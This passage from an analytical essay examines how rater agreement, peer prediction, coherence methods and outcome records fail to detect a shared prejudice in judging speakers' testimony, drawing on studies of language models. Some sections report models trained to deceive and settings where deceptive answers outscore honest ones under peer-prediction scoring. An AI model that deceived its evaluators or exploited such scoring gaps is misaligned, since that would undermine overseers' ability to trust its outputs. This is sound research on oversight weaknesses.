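A judge that can't find its own prejudice could compare its verdicts with other people's. Developers often have several raters label each example and treat agreement as a sign that the label is right. This makes sense if the raters judge separately and make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same prejudiced discourse, they may agree on the wrong label.

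### Estimating reliability from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from records that might contain errors. In a common version of the method, an analyst first treats the majority verdict on each item as the truth and counts how often each rater matches it. She then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, recounts the matches against the new verdicts, and repeats the process until the results stop changing.

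Three raters are enough to show why this can work. Let p be the chance that a rater is right, whether a statement is true or false, and let w = 2p − 1, so that w is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of this is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + w₁w₂)/2.

Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of statements, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products of their w values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so w₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. The first rater therefore has a w of 0.8 and is right 90% of the time. Without anyone checking the statements, the same calculation shows that the second rater is right 80% of the time and the third 70%.

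The calculation needs two assumptions. The first, as *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) explains, is usually that raters do better than chance, at least on average. Without it, w₁ could also be −0.8, and the same agreement rates would fit raters who are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The second, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption, is that the raters' answers are independent given the true answer. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate is exponentially small when the model's assumptions hold. A *shared prejudice*, meaning a distortion common to all the judges whose agreement serves as evidence, breaks the independence assumption.

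### Two worlds with the same ratings

Suppose every rater on a panel accepts the same 60 of 100 statements by B speakers and rejects the other 40. The raters could be right about all 100. Or 80 of the statements could be true, with every rater wrongly rejecting the same 20.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 60 | 80 |
| True statements the raters reject | 0 | 20 |
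| Agreement between any two raters | 100% | 100% |
| Raters' accuracy, estimated from agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Raters' actual accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| B speakers' reliability, estimated from the ratings | 60% | 60% |
| B speakers' actual reliability | 60% | 80% |

Any calculation that uses only the ratings must give the same answer in both worlds. The ratings are equally likely in either world, so by Bayes' rule they leave the odds unchanged. Someone who starts by thinking the two worlds are equally likely will still think so after hearing from ten thousand raters.

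Real raters also make careless mistakes, which can make the problem harder to see. If each rater departs from the shared verdict at random on 5% of statements, the method will estimate that everyone is 95% accurate, even though in the second world they would be right only 77% of the time.

Adding one unprejudiced rater to nine prejudiced ones doesn't help either. In the second world, she accepts all 80 true statements and so disagrees with the majority on 20. The method estimates her accuracy at 80% and theirs at 100%, when in fact hers is 100% and theirs is 80%. It would then give less weight to the only rater who could have corrected the others.

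### Della Penna and Reid's theorem

*Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) proves a related result about raters who want to look well informed. Each item has a true label, Y. Every rater receives a prejudiced signal, U, which carries no information about Y, and informed raters also receive an informative signal, I. A mechanism, meaning any rule that takes the raters' labels as input, has to pick out the raters who are informed and truthful. Every rater wants to be picked, for instance because those picked will get more work.

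An informed rater can report what her evidence suggests, report the prejudice or guess at random, while an uninformed rater can only report the prejudice or guess. The theorem covers mechanisms that succeed when most raters are informed and truthful and the uninformed ones guess. As far as Della Penna and Reid knew, these included every published algorithm for the task.

They describe three equilibria, situations in which no rater can do better by changing strategy alone. In the first, everyone guesses, but this is fragile because two raters who switch strategy together can lead the others to follow. In the second, informed raters tell the truth and the rest guess, which is what the developer wants. In the third, everyone reports the prejudice, because a rater who expects the others to report it is most likely to match them by doing the same.

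The proof compares two situations. In one, all the raters are informed and truthful, so the mechanism should approve them all. In the other, they all report labels based on a shared prejudice, and these happen to have the same distribution as the true labels in the first situation. The mechanism receives the same input both times, so it must either approve the prejudiced raters or fail to approve some of the informed ones.

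The paper's formal set-up is looser than this argument. It draws each rater's prejudiced signal separately, although the third equilibrium needs the signals to match. It also gives the mechanism the frequency of each true label, which could sometimes be used to tell the situations apart. For example, if 80% of B speakers' statements were known to be true, a panel that accepted 60% must have gone wrong. The proof therefore applies to mechanisms that use only the labels, which is the relevant case here because nobody knows how often B speakers are right.

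Della Penna and Reid offer two solutions. The first is to use a small amount of gold-standard data, meaning items whose correct answers are known. Raters who follow the prejudice will get some of these items wrong, and the mechanism can use the raters it has identified to assess others who labelled the same items. In the two-worlds example, none of the 40 rejected statements is true in the first world, and half are true in the second. In the second world, checking five of them at random would turn up at least one true statement about 98% of the time, which would rule out the first world.

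The second way out is to know what the prejudice is. If a developer knows that raters tend to reject any complaint about a respected employer, she can look for raters whose labels follow that pattern. She then knows whose labels to distrust, but not which of the rejected complaints are true.

### Sincere prejudice and strategic prejudice

Della Penna and Reid anticipate the objection that they have only shown that a statistical method fails when its assumptions are false. They reply that rewarding agreement helps to make those assumptions false. In their example, a professor has teaching assistants grade exams and grades none herself. An assistant who expects the others to favour neat handwriting, and expects a reward for agreeing with them, has a reason to favour it too, even if she can tell which answers are correct.

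That is a claim about incentives. The two-worlds example makes a simpler statistical point, which holds even if every rater is sincere and nobody gets paid. Rewarding Tom Robinson's jurors for honesty would not have changed their verdict. The prejudice in the theorem also carries no information, whereas the raters in the second world are right about 80 statements out of 100, and a prejudice that is usually right could be harder to notice.

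Gold-standard data gives strategic raters a reason to report what they already know. Sincere raters already report their best judgment, so the data can show that they are wrong but can't supply the right answers to statements nobody has checked. To get those answers, the developer would have to retrain the raters or find others.

### Truth serum and peer prediction

Economists have tried to reward honest reports that nobody can check. *Peer prediction* pays a person according to how her report compares with other people's. The simplest version pays her for matching someone else, which encourages her to guess the popular answer. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, in which each person answers and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

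This can help a minority that knows something the majority doesn't. Suppose four of ten raters accept a B speaker's statement and six reject it. The six expect only 10% of raters to accept it, while the four, who know about the prejudice, expect 40%. The average prediction is 22%, so "accept" is more common than predicted and scores well despite losing the vote. But a surprisingly common answer can still be wrong, for instance if the four share a mistake that the others don't know about. And if all ten reject the statement and expect everyone else to do so, no answer is more common than predicted, and the predictions, like the ratings, are the same in both worlds.

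Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, identify another weakness: peer prediction always allows equilibria in which people coordinate on something irrelevant. Later designs tried to make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium, but their guarantees assume that each person has only one piece of information about an item. A student grading an essay can see its length and grammatical mistakes without reading it properly, and so can everyone else. Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism that relies only on people's reports, without knowing how their signals are distributed, can guarantee that evaluating carefully and reporting honestly will always be the most rewarding strategy. Such a mechanism can't distinguish the signal it is meant to elicit from one that takes little effort to observe. When people judge testimony, a speaker's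 dialect or group label could be the low-effort signal.

Their remedy is to compare some reports with those of trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants. When there is no trusted report, one scheme they consider uses peer prediction and the other pays a fixed amount. The fixed-payment scheme gives a stronger guarantee of honesty and needs fewer trusted reports than any applicable peer-prediction method they knew of, so comparing people with their peers made things worse. But both schemes assume that the trusted evaluators are unbiased, which a shared prejudice puts in doubt.

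Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's. The second model's score is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The source is the model receiving the score, and the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts. If reading the source's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer from 0.25 to 0.50, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps to predict what others will say. In one impressive result, further training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost when Qiu and colleagues trained it to deceive, even though the expert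 had only 135 million parameters.

But in their theorems, a model is honest if it reports its own answer unchanged, even if it sincerely underrates B speakers. They also show that a large and diverse pool of models can cope with differing beliefs, but they draw that pool from a single population. If the whole population is prejudiced, a larger sample of it will be too.

Their experiments with groups of deceivers suggest what a shared distortion might do. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more of the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others, with a correlation between average scores and accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56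 in general knowledge. Judgments about whom to believe seem closer to general knowledge than to mathematics.

### Coherence among a model's own answers

A developer with a single model can look for agreement among its answers instead. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization, which labels a set of claims as true or false without human help. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time to raise the score

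U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the resulting labels. On a test of common misconceptions, it reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% when trained on the correct labels. In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, it scored 68.0%, higher than the 65.5% it scored when trained on crowdworkers' labels.

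These strong results support the reflection view's claim that a model may know more than its ordinary answers show. But the method can't find everything. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because that preference was unrelated to the model's idea of a good poem.

Prejudice poses the opposite problem, because it may fit the model's ideas too well. Suppose an A speaker and a B speaker contradict each other in each of 100 disputes, and each side is right half the time. Labelling the A speaker right in every dispute creates no contradictions, and each label is easy to predict from the rest, so P is close to 0, its maximum. If the model can't predict from the content who is right, it gives each correct label a probability of about 0.5, so P is 100 × ln 0.5, or about −69, and the prejudiced labels score higher. The correct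 labels could still outscore them if the model had learned enough about the disputes to predict who is right.

The outcome therefore depends on which pattern stands out more to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with several methods of the same family, including one related to Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. They took pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a remark that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation or the tense reduced accuracy much less. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

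The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about maths, so a developer couldn't use low confidence to identify questions with no settled answer. Combining several methods, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues tested small and medium-sized models from 2024, and truth may be more salient in newer ones. But the researchers point out that such failures can go unnoticed when nobody has the right answers.

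*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior (a set of starting expectations) and shows that the most coherent answers are those the prior makes simplest to describe. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest sample of data. This is reassuring for arithmetic, but for credibility it suggests that the most coherent answers will tend to reflect what people usually write about B speakers.

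### How often models make the same mistakes

If one model's coherence isn't enough, a developer might consult several models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

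Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, worked out how much this reduces the value of agreement. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges built from small open models, ρ was 0.206, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent ones. However many judges a developer added at that correlation, the figure would never exceed 1/0.206, or about 5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. In the second world, where every rater makes exactly the same errors, ρ is 1 and any panel is worth one judge.

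More independence doesn't always mean more accuracy. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the majority of those three leading models. Hossain and colleagues could calculate how judges' errors correlate only because they had trusted labels. An analyst who had only the ratings from the second world would find no errors to correlate. Hossain and colleagues advise developers to use a small set of trusted labels to find which mistakes judges share.

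Agreement can be excellent evidence when models have little reason to make the same mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems. On 198 hard science questions, it was unanimously wrong six times. The paper counts four of those cases as genuine errors, and they came from conventions or rules of thumb that all the models had learned. A prejudice absorbed from shared training text seems more like one of those conventions than an arithmetic slip.

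Elsewhere, shared errors are much more common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. People may make more varied mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But none of these studies measured prejudice against social groups, and people who share a prejudice could make much more similar mistakes on the questions it affects.

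*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested ways to break a mistaken consensus. On three sets of medical questions, between 13% and 22% of the models' unanimous answers were wrong, and on a set for experts, 79% were. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 verdicts tested. Showing them retrieved evidence against their answer helped more, overturning 14 to 27% of the wrong verdicts and only 3 to 6% of the right ones, but it left most of the wrong verdicts unchanged.

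### What a reward model learns from prejudiced raters

When raters prefer the answer that doubts a B speaker in 70% of comparisons, a reward model learns to score that answer about 0.85 higher. Hiring more raters with the same prejudice will make the estimate of this gap more precise but won't reduce the gap.

Keeping only the examples on which raters agree is a common way to clean data, but it can make the gap much larger. Suppose ten raters independently judge each comparison, each has a 70% chance of preferring the doubting answer, and the developer keeps a comparison only if at least eight agree. At least eight will favour the doubting answer in about 38% of comparisons and the believing answer in 0.16%. The doubting answer therefore wins 99.6% of the comparisons that are kept, and the gap grows from 0.85 to about 5.5. The filter removes nearly all the evidence that about three in ten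 judgments favoured the believing answer.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a similar problem in simpler models, such as one that decides whom a college admits. It defines *systematic bias* as the share of cases that people label positive minus the share that are actually positive. In the second world, this is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The paper assumes that the model fits its training labels perfectly, so at first it learns the raters' bias, which a better learner would only copy more closely.

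In their set-up, the model later labels most of its own new training examples, while applicants adapt to whatever it rewards. It then accepts a growing share of applicants, even when fewer are qualified. B speakers might likewise learn to write in whatever way a model believes. That would raise their credit without teaching the model how reliable they are.

### When no group of raters is unbiased

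Developers can also compare groups of raters and try to correct for the differences. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) found in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* that native English speakers called 16.9% of a set of Wikipedia comments toxic, while other raters called 11.8% of the same comments toxic. Their method, GroupAnno, treats each rater's bias as the sum of an overall average, the effects of the rater's groups and a personal component. It estimates these biases and the true labels together.

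GroupAnno extends Dawid and Skene's approach and has the same weakness. It takes its first estimate of the truth from the raters' votes and assumes that raters label each comment independently, given its true label. It can therefore detect one group's departure from the rest, but not a bias that all the groups share. If every group rejects the same 20 true statements, the method will treat the rejections as correct and find no bias against B speakers.

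Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, looked for bias in a different kind of label, the outlines that people draw around objects such as skin lesions. They trained a model on some of the images, looked for places in the rest where its confident predictions differed from the human outline, and compared how often this happened for lighter and darker skin. They call the results proxies because the model may have learned systematic errors of its own. If the people drawing the outlines had made the same mistake throughout the data, the model could learn to repeat it, and the comparison would then miss it.

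Parikh and colleagues' repair uses one group's images as a reference and trains the model to draw every outline in the style that raters used for that group. This works only if the reference group's outlines are more accurate than the others. Parikh and colleagues can choose the reference automatically by picking the group whose labels the model learns most easily, but they warn that this group's images may simply be easier. The labels might also be easy to learn because they reflect a consistent prejudice.

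The same difficulty arises with raters who judge testimony. If B raters have absorbed half the prejudice, they will accept 70 of the 100 statements by B speakers, while A raters accept 60. Any weighted average of the two figures will fall between 60 and 70, and a developer cannot learn from either group's ratings that the true number is 80.

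## Whether outcome records repair credibility judgments

The developer could learn that 80 of the 100 statements were true by checking them, but not from any panel's ratings. The outcome view assumes that a model will use a record of such checks if it has one, and that the record will reflect how reliable the speakers are. Experiments with recent models partly support the first assumption. The second is weaker, because prejudice can influence which statements people check and even how accurate the speakers become.

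### The two-urn game

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold and colleagues tested how models treat reports in a game with a correct answer. The red urn holds mostly red chips, and the blue urn holds the same share of blue ones. The model is told that share, the chance that the game is using the red urn, and the colour of one chip from the chosen urn. A simulated reporter then draws another chip and announces its colour. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this. The model rates the reporter's reliability from 0 to 1, then gives its final belief about which urn is in use.

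Bayes' rule determines what the report is worth. Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and the reporter announces a red one. If the reporter's reliability is q, the report multiplies the odds of the red urn by

(0.3 + 0.4q) / (0.7 − 0.4q).

If the reporter is always right, the report's likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, the same as for a chip the model sees directly. If the reporter is right 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.6. At 50% it is exactly 1, so a model that answers 0.5 has ignored the report. Ignoring the report seems to be a separate choice and not just strong distrust, because many answers were exactly 0.5 but at most 1.4% of any model's answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

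Only the description of the reporter changed. The 22 descriptions included "another participant", someone left-handed, people of various races and nationalities, and Black or white professors and schoolchildren. Each of ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic played 30 sessions with each description, 6,600 in all. The table covers nine of the configurations. "Low" and "high" refer to how much the model reasoned before answering. The last column gives average trust in Black reporters minus average trust in white ones, with each discarded report counted as 0.5.

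| Configuration | Discarded, Black | Discarded, white | Trust if assessed, Black | Trust if assessed, white | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
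| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

Luna at high effort had the widest gap, discarding 46% of reports from speakers described as Black and 9% from speakers described as white. When it did assess a report, it trusted the Black speakers slightly more, so an auditor who left out the discarded reports would conclude that the model favours Black speakers. Average trust can also hide the gap in discarded reports. Luna discarded 27% of reports from a Black male professor and 10% from a white one, but its average trust in both was 0.77.

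Most of the other models didn't share this pattern. Terra discarded reports from white speakers more often, Opus discarded none, and the racial differences for Haiku and Sonnet were not significant. So the experiment shows that a model can ignore a group's testimony without rating the group as less honest, but not that models usually do. The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, is missing from the table because a safety filter blocked 54% of its sessions, including 66% of those with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one.

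Arnold and colleagues think the credibility deficit comes from training that discourages models from using race in their judgments. Luna often justified discarding a report by saying it had not used the participant's race. It also seemed to react more to the word for a group than to the group itself. In English, 65% of its justifications for discarding the "Black" participant's reports mentioned identity. In Spanish, none did when the participant was labeled *negro*, compared with 70% when the label was *afrodescendiente*. If they are right, the deficit results from an attempt to prevent prejudice rather than from prejudiced text.

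### Warnings, scores and revealed truth

A developer might first try to fix the problem with an instruction. When the researchers warned luna at low effort that the participant's reports were not always accurate, its trust in the reports it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but the share of reports it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black speakers and from 13% to 37% for white speakers. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it discarded most reports from everyone.

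The researchers then used a version of the Brier score to score the model's stated reliability against what the reporter had drawn. In one version of the game, they told the model about the score but never told it whether a report was true. Luna at low effort discarded nearly every report in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Terra and Sonnet also discarded most reports. Haiku discarded fewer than before, and Opus didn't change.

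Under this score, a model's best answer is the average of the reliabilities it treats as possible, weighted by their probabilities. If it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, that average is 0.5. The score therefore rewards a model with no information about a reporter for answering 0.5, even though that answer gives the reporter's claims no weight.

Revealing the truth after each round made the difference. Luna's trust rose from 0.51 in the first round to 0.76 in the twelfth, for Black and white reporters alike. Its answers followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as

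(true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2).

After eleven reports, 80% of them true, the rule gives (8.8 + 1)/13, or about 0.75. In four of the five configurations that played this version, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters was below 0.02 by the last rounds. Opus was one of the four, but it began by trusting the Black reporter more, at 0.90 compared with 0.82 for the white one, and its trust in both fell to about the same level as the record grew.

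This is good evidence that models can let a record override their first impressions, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers gave the two reporters identical records, and the model learned the truth about every report, even the ones it had ignored. It also had twelve rounds, which is a lot of chances to correct itself. Three of the five configurations trusted almost nobody in the first round, and a resident who sends a single comment to a public consultation has no later rounds in which to build a record.

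The repair also lasts only while the model has the record in its context, so a developer would have to supply the record every time or train the model on it.

### How far a record carries

People's track records cover only claims that somebody can check, but people also report things that nobody can check. A tenant who has been right about her heating for years may say that a caretaker threatened her. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far six models apply a person's record on one subject to their claims about another.

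The models read about an invented village where two people, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level every week. A log showed that one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of other events in the village. For example, a recurring fever might come from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. The models rated how likely each explanation was, from 0 to 100, for eight such pairs. The table shows how many more points an explanation got when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

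| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, as a resident | Spiritual cause, as a resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
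| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five of the six models used the forecasting record to judge claims about natural causes, but hardly used it for claims about spiritual ones. Llama used the record almost only for new forecasts. It didn't favour the better forecaster even on other claims about the same river, such as whether the ford had once been deeper.

The models rated the spiritual explanations at 7 or less when nobody endorsed them, which might have been too low for anyone's endorsement to matter. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where people believe in spirits. Ratings without an endorsement rose to between 26 and 63. In four models the record still had much less effect on ratings of spiritual causes than of natural ones, but in Qwen the difference disappeared. The models gave only one answer to each prompt in this version,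 so the smaller differences may not mean much.

Limiting a record by subject is sensible, because someone who reads rivers well may know nothing about ghosts or goats. Four of the models still gave her 20 points or more for a view about goat pens and similar matters. Guan never specified what had really caused the fever, so nobody can say whether that is too much. In general, applying a record too broadly gives a credibility excess to whoever has had the chance to build one, while applying it too narrowly leaves a prejudice in place on every subject that nobody can check.

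The models' judgments also depended on how the forecasters said they knew. In one version, the better forecaster reported reading a marked post in the water, and in another, hearing from a river spirit. The log was the same, but all six models gave the second forecaster about 5 to 18 points less extra credit on natural causes. Haiku and Qwen deducted about as much for a forecaster who relied on an intuitive sense of the river, so they may have been reacting to the lack of a checkable method. Either way, people whose community explains its knowledge in unfamiliar terms could earn an excellent record and get less credit for it than others would.

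### Records that cover only what people believed

In the urn game, the researchers revealed the truth about every report. But a housing office is more likely to send an inspector when it believes the tenant, so its record contains outcomes mainly for complaints that somebody already believed. This *selective verification* can hide the mistakes that the record is supposed to expose.

The panel described earlier accepted 60 of 100 statements by B speakers. In the first world, the 40 statements it rejected were all false, but in the second, 20 of them were true. If checkers follow up only the 60 accepted statements, they will find all 60 true in both worlds, and the panel will look perfect. Checking the same 60 more carefully wouldn't reveal which world the panel is in. If the office also recorded every rejected complaint as unfounded, its figures would put B speakers' accuracy at 60%, and the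 record would seem to confirm the prejudice.

Random checks on the rejected statements would expose the error, as the earlier example of five checks showed. In the second world, where the panel was wrong about half of the 40 statements it rejected, ten checks would have only about a 0.0002 chance of missing the error. If only two of the 40 were true, ten checks would miss both 56% of the time. Ten checks also give a poor estimate of the error's size. If five of the ten prove true, anywhere from about 9 to 31 of the 40 could reasonably be true, which would put B speakers' reliability between 69% and 91%.

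Machine learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. That paper's main example was bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that a bank, similarly, has repayment records only for the loans it makes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, policing and social media moderation.

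Statisticians usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the cases that most resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. One reason is that there may be no similar cases to reweight. An office that rejects every complaint of a certain kind, for example, has no accepted complaints of that kind to learn from.

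Retraining a model on outcomes only from the people it chose to trust can increase a bias. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with the example of a lender whose applicants would all repay. A tenth of the applicants belong to one type, and the lender's model has a single setting for how strongly it favours that type. At any setting above zero, it lends only to them. They all repay, so retraining on the results raises the setting to its maximum. If the lender had seen everyone's outcomes, the same training would have set it to zero. A model that slightly favours A speakers at first could likewise become more biased if it learned only from the reports it had believed, even if everybody was telling the truth.

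Selective verification also corrects credibility excesses better than deficits. A listener who believes a speaker too readily will act on some false statements and discover the mistake, but one who believes her too little will reject true statements and may never learn that they were true.

Bad luck early on can have the same effect. Suppose a model checks five reports from each group and goes on checking only groups whose record is at least 65% true. A group whose reports are true 80% of the time has about a 26% chance of getting three or fewer of the first five right. The model will then stop checking that group and keep its low estimate. If all five reports are true instead, the model will go on checking and eventually lower its estimate to 80%.

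Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, found a similar effect in language models. The models recommended people for 40 jobs in an imaginary city whose residents came from four villages. For each job they chose one applicant and learned only whether that person was a good fit. People from every village were equally likely to succeed, but the models began to send people from different villages into different kinds of work, and they did so more than human participants. Newer and larger models did this more than older ones, perhaps because they drew firmer conclusions from their first few results.

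The villages were invented, so the models could not have learned prejudice about them from their training text. A record that a model gathers through its own choices can therefore create prejudice as well as preserve it.

### Distrust that makes itself accurate

A developer could check every statement and still get a misleading record if disbelief had made the speakers less reliable. De Bruin (2025), in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, argues that credibility deficits can be self-fulfilling in this way. Fricker noticed this in the case of Marge Sherwood, who grows agitated and half contradicts herself after people have dismissed her suspicions for long enough. Herbert Greenleaf can then point to her behaviour as proof that he was right. Fricker argues that her later behaviour doesn't justify his original judgment, because the evidence didn't support it when he made it.

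De Bruin explains the mechanism with a 1993 model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. Employers can't see directly how skilled an applicant is. They assume without good reason that workers of colour have trained less, so they ask these workers for more proof of their skills. Training then benefits workers of colour less, so fewer of them train. This makes the employers' assumption correct, even if no employer dislikes workers of colour.

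The same could happen with testimony. Suppose a tenant can keep a daily log of her heating, which makes her complaints more accurate but takes enough effort that she will do it only if the benefit to her is above 20. Being believed is worth 100 to her. If a log raises her chance of being believed from 40% to 80%, the benefit is 40 and she will keep one. If the office distrusts her group so much that a log raises her chance only from 10% to 25%, the benefit is 15 and she won't. Two groups with the same abilities can end up with different records of accuracy because the office trusted them differently from the start.

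Suppose B speakers' reliability falls from 80% to 60% for this reason. A model that credits them at 60% is perfectly calibrated. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24, and raising its estimate to 80% would increase the penalty to 0.28, so training on outcomes would preserve the discount. The 60% estimate meets both standards of fair credit because it matches the speakers' actual reliability and fits the evidence.

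Some evidence of this process comes from workplaces. De Bruin describes a 2017 study by Glover, Pallais and Pariente of cashiers in a French supermarket chain. Cashiers of North African or sub-Saharan African origin scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers when their manager was prejudiced. The most likely reason was that these managers spent less time with them and so supervised them less. Across the whole chain, minority and majority cashiers were equally productive because the company had set a higher standard when hiring minority cashiers, who outperformed their colleagues under unprejudiced managers. The overall figures hid both this higher standard and the harm that prejudiced managers were doing.

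Scanning groceries isn't testimony, though De Bruin considers it elitist to exclude practical skill from the subject. He knows of no similar study of jobs that consist mainly of knowing and reporting things. Being disbelieved plausibly makes people's statements less accurate, but nobody has measured how often or by how much.

A medical example shows more clearly how accuracy can mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy only to the dying patients who are likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts earlier death for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do. Suppose that, with treatment, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones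 survive for six months. If the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival rate might fall to 30%. The gap between the groups would then double, so the model would seem better at telling them apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider doctors who used to treat everyone or no one and now follow the model. They prove that if the model is calibrated both before and after this change, using it made no difference to patients. The doctors' decisions either stayed the same or changed only where the treatment has no effect.

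For testimony, this means a successful repair could look like a failure. Suppose B speakers are right 60% of the time because the office has long ignored them, and a developer raises the model's estimate to 70%. The office starts to act on their complaints, the tenants start keeping logs again, and their reliability rises to 80%. The model's estimate is now 10 points too low, even though the change helped the tenants.

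Figures from before a model came into use could reveal a decline that the model caused. They would help less if people had by then discounted what group B said for generations, because the earlier figures would already reflect the damage.

### Remedies and their costs

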